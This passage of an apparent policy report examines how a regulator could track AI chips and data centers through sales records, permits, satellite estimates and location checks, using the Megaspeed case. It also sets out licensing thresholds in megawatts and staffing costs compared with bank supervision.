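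Matching fails if someone falsifies the paperwork. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. That is still an accusation, but in another case a Texas man and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. He and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s in about seven months. At an assumed $35,000 each, that is about 4,600 chips. A buyer who put them all in one place could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in under 90 days.

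Sales records also omit chips that a company designs and installs in its own data centers, as Google and Amazon do. To learn about these chips, the regulator would have to ask the company or the factory that made them.

A regulator would get the site list mainly from utilities and local authorities. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how its researchers track data centers, gives the example of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. Many of the new sources of electricity demand that MISO reported in 2024 were large data centers. US sites also normally need an air-quality permit, because their backup diesel generators pollute. The permit application includes the number and size of the generators, and often the address, the owner and blueprints. Generator capacity can indicate a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup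 than they would need to keep everything running.

| Source | What it reveals | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales records | First buyer, type and number of chips | At shipment | Resale, smuggling and chips made for the designer's own use |
| Server assemblers' deliveries | Delivery address and serial numbers | At delivery | Later moves and false paperwork |
| Company filings | Directors, debts and sometimes large customers | Quarterly for listed companies, months after the year ends for many private ones | Most users, and owners behind other companies |
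| Power connections | Maximum electricity supply | Often years before opening | On-site power plants and the kind of computing |
| Building and air permits | Address, facility owner, planned buildings and generators | Usually before construction | Changes of plan, tenants and places that publish nothing |
| Satellite images | Construction progress and cooling equipment | Days or weeks after a change | Chips, users and underground halls |

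The site records tend to arrive first but are the least specific. A 100-megawatt grid connection might supply AI chips or ordinary web servers, and the applicant may be an obscure project company. A regulator would often have to wait for the chip deliveries to learn what the building was for.

### How much outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers hub is a public database that shows what outsiders can learn about these sites. Its researchers start with news, social media, permits and satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings they found to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

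The cooling equipment is the most useful of these for measuring a site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the chillers protecting billions of dollars of hardware are hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling indicates how much electricity they can draw. The researchers count the units and their fans, measure them, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products:

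**power for computing equipment = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

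They can then divide the power for computing by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. At Abilene, estimates of each building's total power from six sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. If the building needs 1.4 megawatts for every megawatt that reaches the computing equipment, about 105 megawatts are left for computing. At 2.1 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, the number Crusoe designed each building to hold. Epoch AI relied partly on company statements about Abilene, which makes the match less impressive.

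Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch had adjusted the model using the same data, so it could be less accurate at new sites. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

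That accuracy is good enough to expose an operator that reports 20,000 of its 40,000 chips, but probably not one that reports 30,000.

The type of chip adds more uncertainty. Companies often don't disclose it, so Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was acquiring a quarter earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site had 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. It projects 904,000 H100e and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 times as much compute per megawatt. An owner that replaced old chips with new ones could therefore gain a lot of compute without adding much visible cooling.

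As of December 3, 2026, the hub covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of its sites are in the United States, and it generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts are missing and could together hold a lot of compute. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips.

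The missing small sites are a serious gap for a regulator. About 13,000 Blackwell GPUs drawing only about 29 megawatts could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. A run at the EU's threshold needs about 3 megawatts, which an ordinary-looking commercial building could supply.

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this "speculative". Epoch often can't tell which developer rents a site from a hyperscaler, or how much of the site that developer rents.

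A government could do better than Epoch AI by demanding unpublished permits and meter readings, or by sending an inspector to count the racks. It would still need people who can read satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain image analysis in detail, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

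### Checking where a chip is

A chip's location is easier to check remotely than its use, because no signal can travel faster than light. In the most secure version of the check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the exchange:

**greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

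Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The practical limit is nearer 400 kilometres, because light travels about a third more slowly through optical fibre. Hong Kong is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds.

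An operator can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so a fast answer proves that the chip is nearby. A slow one may mean only that the network is busy. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, but it would still be hard to tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water, because 30 kilometres adds only about 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip. The method also depends on the key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

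Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it was expanding its export-control checks. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that GPU clouds outside the United States must now install its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses server readings and response times to check whether chips are where they should be. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had described a narrower version, in which cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

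The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were worth 2.5 H100s, 100,000 GPUs would be only a little over 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The new requirement should increase that share, but it doesn't cover American GPU clouds or chips from other makers. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers.

Congress may make location checks a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced AI chips before companies can export them. Legis1, which covers legislation, reports that the department would have 180 days to put the requirement into effect. Besides checks based on response times, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed periodic on-site audits, or certification by an American company that it still securely controlled the chips.

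Nvidia has said it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. A location check needs only a response from the chip, so the two sides may disagree less on this point than their public statements suggest.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks, reported that senators planned to include it in the annual defense bill. On December 3, Congress was still considering tighter chip controls, some of which could go into the defense bill, according to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026).

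A regulator could not learn from the act or from Nvidia's location check who was using a chip or what for. A Chinese company could rent 1,000 H100s in Singapore over the internet, and every chip would pass the check, though the data center would need a license under the November rule. A developer could also use more than 10^26 operations to train a model on chips that never left their approved building.

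### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a GPU cloud in Singapore, bought enough chips to stand out in Nvidia's sales records, yet outsiders still can't be sure who controlled it or used its machines. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company registered in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its sole owner since November 2023 has been Swiftdata, another Singapore company, which was then weeks old.

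Megaspeed's accounts show assets of $33 million in 2023 and $3 billion in 2024. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI puts the average cost of servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so $4.6 billion would buy about 177 megawatts. That is enough for roughly 118,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, several times as many as a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs.

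According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce detected suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, US agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed a woman the departments identify as its chief executive. According to Liang, she had stopped being managing director in November 2023, and Singapore's company register lists someone else as the sole director, so a regulator that relied on the register would have contacted the wrong person.

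What Nvidia knew before June 2025 is in dispute, though it had always known how many chips it was selling, at least directly. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, writes that chief executive Jensen Huang's defense is that Nvidia didn't know of any diversion. A Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told the company. On December 1, Huang told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Hanson points out that Huang's written statement for the Senate two days later said only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Senators from both parties questioned him about the sales at the Senate hearing, which Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

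The allegations go further than the official findings. In October 2025, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) published a letter repeating press reports of near-empty offices and of a Malaysian data center where US officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes. Boxed chips use no electricity, so finding them required an in-person inspection; neither a power meter nor a location check would have detected them.

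Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026. One of the six belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes, doesn't state that any took place. Singapore was continuing its own investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

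Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspectors, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If regulators had kept a register of serial numbers and delivery addresses since 2023, much of that census would have only required comparing two lists.

### Which evidence improves as operators multiply

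Chip sales records are more useful to a regulator when growth comes from GPU clouds and national clusters, because these operators buy from the same few chipmakers. One report from Nvidia could cover 200 GPU clouds almost as easily as ten. Growth at Google or Amazon puts more of the world's compute in chips that have no outside buyer, so sales records don't cover them. The records also become less useful as chips age and their first owners sell them in smaller lots.

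Location checks remain effective for a similar reason. Nvidia can require every new customer to run the same software, and a small GPU cloud is less able to refuse than Microsoft. Company filings may also become more useful if more GPU clouds list their shares, although a private company like Megaspeed may reveal little until its annual accounts are published.

Satellite images become less useful as operators spread the same capacity over more sites. One gigawatt split into 29-megawatt sites would fill about 34 buildings. Each could complete a 10^26 run in 90 days but would be well below the size that Epoch AI finds reliably. Most would still have permits and power connections, but the records would be spread across dozens of local authorities and utilities, some of which publish nothing.

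New operators weaken ownership checks most, because each may have its own parent companies, lenders and resellers to investigate. The Commerce Department needed Nvidia's records and a visit to Singapore to investigate one company. A regulator could use sales records to choose which operators to investigate this closely, starting with any whose purchases have grown much faster than their known business.

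## What supervising more operators costs and what it misses

Supervising AI operators involves three kinds of work. The first is licensing and inspection, which grows with the number of operators and sites because a regulator has to find out who owns each company, read its contracts and visit its buildings. The second is reading reports, which grows with the much smaller number of very large customers. The third is combining records to add up what each customer used at all its suppliers, which gets harder as developers rent from more companies.

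### What each extra operator adds

A regulator's first few inspections would cover most of the world's AI chips. The table below uses the earlier ownership estimates for the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100e. It assumes that GPU clouds held one-eighth of the total, the low end of the earlier estimate, and that licensing, inspecting and following up with each operator takes two full-time staff. The staffing figure is only an illustration.

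| Group | Operators | Share of world AI compute | Average share each | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 5 | 71% | 14% | 10 |
| CoreWeave and SpaceX | 2 | 7% | 3.5% | 4 |
| Other GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis rated | 83 | about 8% | 0.1% | 166 |
| GPU clouds it tracked but did not rate | 125 | under 1% | 0.005% | 250 |

The other 14% or so belongs to Chinese companies, national projects and firms such as Tesla that run chips for their own use.

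Two people would be too few to supervise Google, which has far more sites than a small GPU cloud. But even if supervising each hyperscaler took 20 staff, each of them would cover about 142,000 H100e, compared with about 9,000 per employee at the 83 smaller rated companies.

Chip counts understate the value of the later inspections, because a regulator looking for an undeclared training run may learn more from one poorly documented cluster than from another visit to a Microsoft site it already knows well. This is only true if the cluster has enough chips for such a run, which is the main argument for a size limit.

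### A size limit in megawatts

The 32,500 H100s that could complete 10^26 operations in 90 days would draw about 45 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. The Colossus 1 figures in Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic's Infrastructure Commitments So Far* also come to roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. A regulator could license only operators with more than 45 megawatts of AI chips and require the rest just to keep records.

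There is no public list of operators above that size, so any count is an estimate. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX all exceed it easily. Leaving out the GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis didn't rate, the other owners had about 4.3 million H100e in total, enough for at most 131 clusters of 32,500.

The real number must be lower, because some owners have far more chips than others. Suppose the second-largest owner in each group has half as many chips as the largest, the third-largest has a third as many, and so on, a pattern that many markets roughly follow. About nine of the 83 smaller rated GPU clouds would then exceed the limit, as would about 16 of the remaining owners if there are 100 of them. That brings the total to 32 operators, which together would hold about 90% of the world's AI compute.

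This count is rough because it includes Chinese owners that US and European regulators couldn't inspect and companies whose chips are spread over sites too small for a large run. Still, at two staff per operator, supervising 32 operators would take 64 people, and supervising all 215 in the table would take 430.

The limit has to fall as chips improve:

**power limit = training threshold ÷ (peak operations per joule × utilization × time)**

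An H100 and its supporting equipment can perform about 7 × 10^11 operations per joule of electricity. A Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast and draws about 2.2 kilowatts, so it can perform about 1.1 × 10^12 operations per joule.

| Training threshold | Chip | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | H100 | 32,500 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^26 | Blackwell | 13,000 | 29 megawatts |
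| 10^26 | A successor with the same gain in efficiency | Depends on its speed | 18 megawatts |
| 10^25 | Blackwell | 1,300 | 3 megawatts |

If the regulator left the limit at 45 megawatts, an operator with 20,000 Blackwell GPUs, which use 44 megawatts, would not need a license. It could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days.

A limit set in operations per second, like the one in Executive Order 14110, wouldn't need adjusting for each new chip. The regulator could then use megawatts only to find buildings worth checking. But the limit would have to be lower than the order's 10^20, because a cluster of 32,500 H100s falls below that.

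On the same assumptions, a lower limit designed for the EU's threshold of 10^25 would cover about 190 operators, including every GPU cloud that SemiAnalysis rated. Licensing them would take 380 people instead of 64. The number of operators able to complete a 10^26 run in 90 days would also rise, from 32 to about 83, if every owner's holdings tripled during 2026, as the world's total did in 2025.

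### Joining one customer's records

Anthropic's 2026 contracts show why records from different operators need to be combined. Its purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The table lists Anthropic's main suppliers and some smaller ones, but leaves out the companies that lease it chips or buildings for its dedicated sites.

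| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Capacity, where known | How the supplier identifies Anthropic in its 2026 securities filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, 2026–2033 | More than 1 gigawatt planned for 2026 | As "a private company" |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | More than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus II | By name in its prospectus, then as "Customer B" |
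| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, 2026–2036 | Nearly 1 gigawatt planned by the end of 2026 | By name |
| Nscale | $45 billion over six years | About 460 megawatts, starting in late 2027 | By name |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, 2026–2033 | Up to 1 gigawatt | Not by name |
| Lambda | About $35 billion | – | Still a private company |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion over seven years | – | By name |
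| CoreWeave | Reportedly $6.8 billion over several years | – | Not in its filings |

Sean gives the minimum payments to the three large clouds, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the Nscale details, and Converge Digest gives most of the capacity figures. Some of this computing may never be delivered. Cape Fear Advisors report that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

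*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with the filings its suppliers, investors and landlords made with the US securities regulator that year. It found 18 relationships, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company separately. Both sides named each other in only four. Akamai named Anthropic, for example, but the prospectus didn't mention Akamai. Neither company's filings mentioned Anthropic's contract with CoreWeave, which CoreWeave had announced in a press release.

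Suppliers were more likely to name Anthropic when its contract was large compared with their own revenue. The annual value of Nscale's contract is about 23 times its revenue, while Google's minimum is about 4% of Alphabet's. Amazon is the exception, naming Anthropic although the contract is only about 1.5% of its revenue. Companies have to tell investors about contracts that could affect the share price, so a hyperscaler may leave out a contract that supplies a very large amount of computing. A compute regulator would therefore need a reporting rule based on the amount of computing, whatever the supplier's size.

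The regulator would also need suppliers to report customers whose use falls below the training threshold. Suppose a developer splits 10^26 operations evenly among four suppliers. Each provides 2.5 × 10^25, the equivalent of about 8,100 H100s for 90 days, so none would have to report under a 10^26 rule. The regulator would catch this developer if suppliers had to report at a quarter of the threshold. To catch a developer with ten suppliers, it would have to set the reporting level at a tenth, and the reports would then include many more customers who never came near 10^26.

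Joining records would matter most for developers close to the threshold. Anthropic is far above it. The 1.19 million H100e it was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 operations about every two and a half days at 40% utilization, and a single large supplier would notice that without help from the others. For a company of this size, the joined total is more useful for checking what the company reports. If Anthropic reported how much compute it had used for training, research and customers, the three figures should add up to roughly what its suppliers had provided.

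Getting a usable total would take a lot of work. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so the regulator would have to set a speed and a utilization rate for each type, or collect chip-hours and convert them itself.

Suppliers might also record the same developer under different names, especially if it signs contracts through subsidiaries. Financial regulators had this problem after the 2008 crisis and introduced a 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, that stays the same wherever a company trades. Compute providers could ask every large customer for one.

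Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to find customers who split their work across providers, but warned that US antitrust law might prevent competitors from doing so. They asked the government to publish guidance. A regulator that collected the records itself would avoid most of this problem and simplify the work. If 32 operators compared customer lists directly, they would have 496 pairs of lists to check, while a central regulator would receive 32 lists.

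### Training at more than one site

A developer may get a quarter of its computing from each of four suppliers without using all four to train the same model. Whether it could do so depends on how well training works across separate sites.

Large companies already train models across sites they control. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centers connected by its own network. Amazon's system for Anthropic in Indiana had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips when it opened, and Converge Digest reports that it supports training across the whole campus. Longer distances are harder, as SpaceX found when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other campuses. Converge Digest argues that connecting chips, buildings and campuses has become a bigger engineering problem than the chips themselves.

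Public attempts to train on machines with different owners have been much smaller. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect led a group that trained INTELLECT-1 on machines in several countries. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. The gap has probably narrowed since then.

It seems uncommon for one frontier pre-training run to use clusters belonging to four unrelated companies. It is easier to use one supplier for pre-training and another for reinforcement learning, and developers with many suppliers have ordinary business reasons to do so. There is little evidence, because developers rarely disclose where they trained a model. A size limit should at least count linked sites together, as the November export rule does.

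### What bank supervision suggests

A small agency can receive reports from thousands of companies, as one already does in US banking. The United States had more than 4,000 banks in 2023, 36 of them with assets above $100 billion, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Banks send reports on their customers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Egan and Heim put its 2024 budget at $229 million, including funding for 350 staff.

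FinCEN received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2023. That is more than 70,000 reports per employee, so the staff could not read most of them. Investigators mainly search the reports for names they already have. There would be far fewer reports on compute. If 32 operators each reported on ten large customers twice a year, the regulator would receive 640 reports, which a handful of specialists could read properly.

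Banks do most of the monitoring for financial crime themselves. According to figures that Egan and Heim cite, financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, nearly 180 times FinCEN's budget. The Federal Reserve and other agencies also send examiners into banks, so FinCEN's staff is only part of the public cost. A compute regulator without such partners would have to do the inspections itself.

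Both bank customers and banks have defeated the system. Customers used shell companies to hide who owned an account. FinCEN responded with a rule, in force from January 2024, that made companies disclose who controlled them, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving some 92% of its transaction volume outside its automatic monitoring for six years. It was one of the ten largest banks in the country, so a compute regulator shouldn't assume that a large operator with a compliance department is careful.

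Congress made it a crime for bank customers to split deposits to avoid a report. A compute law could likewise make it a crime for developers to split their work among suppliers to avoid one. This would deter established companies, but prosecutors would have to prove that a developer used several suppliers to avoid a report, and most developers have good commercial reasons to use more than one.

### The staff available in Washington

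If the United States created a reporting scheme, BIS would be the obvious agency to run it because it already enforces the export rules on AI chips. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. BIS's fiscal 2026 budget was $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

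The agency asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. If those positions are its whole staff, the staff would be 84% larger than in 2024. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers to advise on licenses and testify in criminal cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

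These staff have many other duties. BIS controls exports of many technologies besides AI chips, and the new agents' main task would be to stop smuggling to China and other rivals. Supervising 32 operators would take 64 staff, about 11% of the positions BIS had in 2024, and supervising all the operators in the first table would take 430, almost three-quarters of those positions.

Supervising more operators would cost little compared with what the industry spends. Dividing BIS's 2026 budget by its 2024 positions gives about $400,000 per position, so 64 staff would cost about $26 million a year and 430 about $173 million. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft alone average roughly $34 billion a year, by Sean's calculation, and a 0.5% fee on those payments would roughly cover the larger team. Hiring would probably be harder than raising the money, because the agency needs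 engineers who can read a cluster's logs, and AI companies pay them very well.

### Why supervision might scale

Supervision could remain manageable because few companies train frontier models. Five US developers used about 38% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. A regulator that knew their suppliers could concentrate on those contracts, even if many other GPU clouds rented chips to everyone else. If only operators above a certain size needed licenses, there would be perhaps 32 to license. With standard forms and a common customer code, each additional report would cost very little to process, and consolidation among GPU clouds might further reduce the number of companies.

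Interconnected made an early version of this case in 2023, contrasting the thousands of banks with "only a handful of clouds". It also argued that hyperscalers were already good at compliance because banks were among their most demanding customers. This is less true of newer operators. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's contracts in the year to August 2026 included one with a week-old startup. A company that young would have to build its customer checks from scratch, although it would also have few customers to check.

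Interconnected expected its own proposal to strengthen the largest clouds, because they could afford the paperwork and new competitors could not. A size limit reduces this problem by exempting small companies, but a GPU cloud that grew past the limit would face costs that its larger rivals barely noticed. The blog also doubted that a compute threshold was the right trigger, arguing that the government would want to know if a terrorist group ran even a tiny job in an American company's data center. A size limit would exempt many of the operators where that might happen, so screening for dangerous customers would need its own rule for providers of every size.

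### Why it might not

A single careless operator could undermine the scheme, because a developer that wants to avoid questions needs only one provider that won't ask them, and the number of possible providers is growing. But the provider would need a cluster large enough for a frontier run, which limits the search to operators that should already have a license. The regulator could inspect the newest and fastest-growing of these first, and ask chip makers to stop supplying any that refused to cooperate. Careless operators would then be easier to find and punish, but TD Bank's six years of failure suggest that this could still take a long time.

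Foreign hosts are a more serious problem because a regulator cannot inspect a site abroad without the host government's agreement. Banking has institutions for cross-border oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and lists countries that don't meet them, so that banks elsewhere scrutinize customers from those countries more closely. The Egmont Group connects the financial intelligence agencies of 166 jurisdictions. Egan and Heim wanted similar cooperation on compute, but no comparable body exists, so the main pressure on a host country is still US control over chips. For now, a reporting scheme would probably work best among the few countries that host most of the large clusters and are willing to exchange records.

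The hardest objection to answer is that the compute needed for a given capability falls over time. Suppose that training a model with a given capability took 10^26 operations at the end of 2025, and the requirement then fell by a factor of three in a year, the slowest rate that Barnett cites. The same capability would then take about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, or roughly 10,800 H100s for 90 days. If every operator's holdings also tripled in that year, all of the roughly 190 operators counted earlier could train such a model, up from 32 at the start. The regulator would need six times as many licensing staff after one year to monitor the same capability.

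Egan and Heim proposed reviewing the threshold regularly and allowed for raising it if society became better at managing the risks. A threshold that rose with the largest training runs would keep the number of supervised operators small. The regulator would then see each new capability when a leading developer first trained a model that had it, but would not monitor the cheaper versions that later spread to everyone else. Whether that is acceptable depends on the capability. A few years' warning might be enough to prepare for better automated hacking, because software companies can fix weaknesses in the meantime. It would help less with a model that could design a biological weapon, because the danger would remain after the monitoring stopped.
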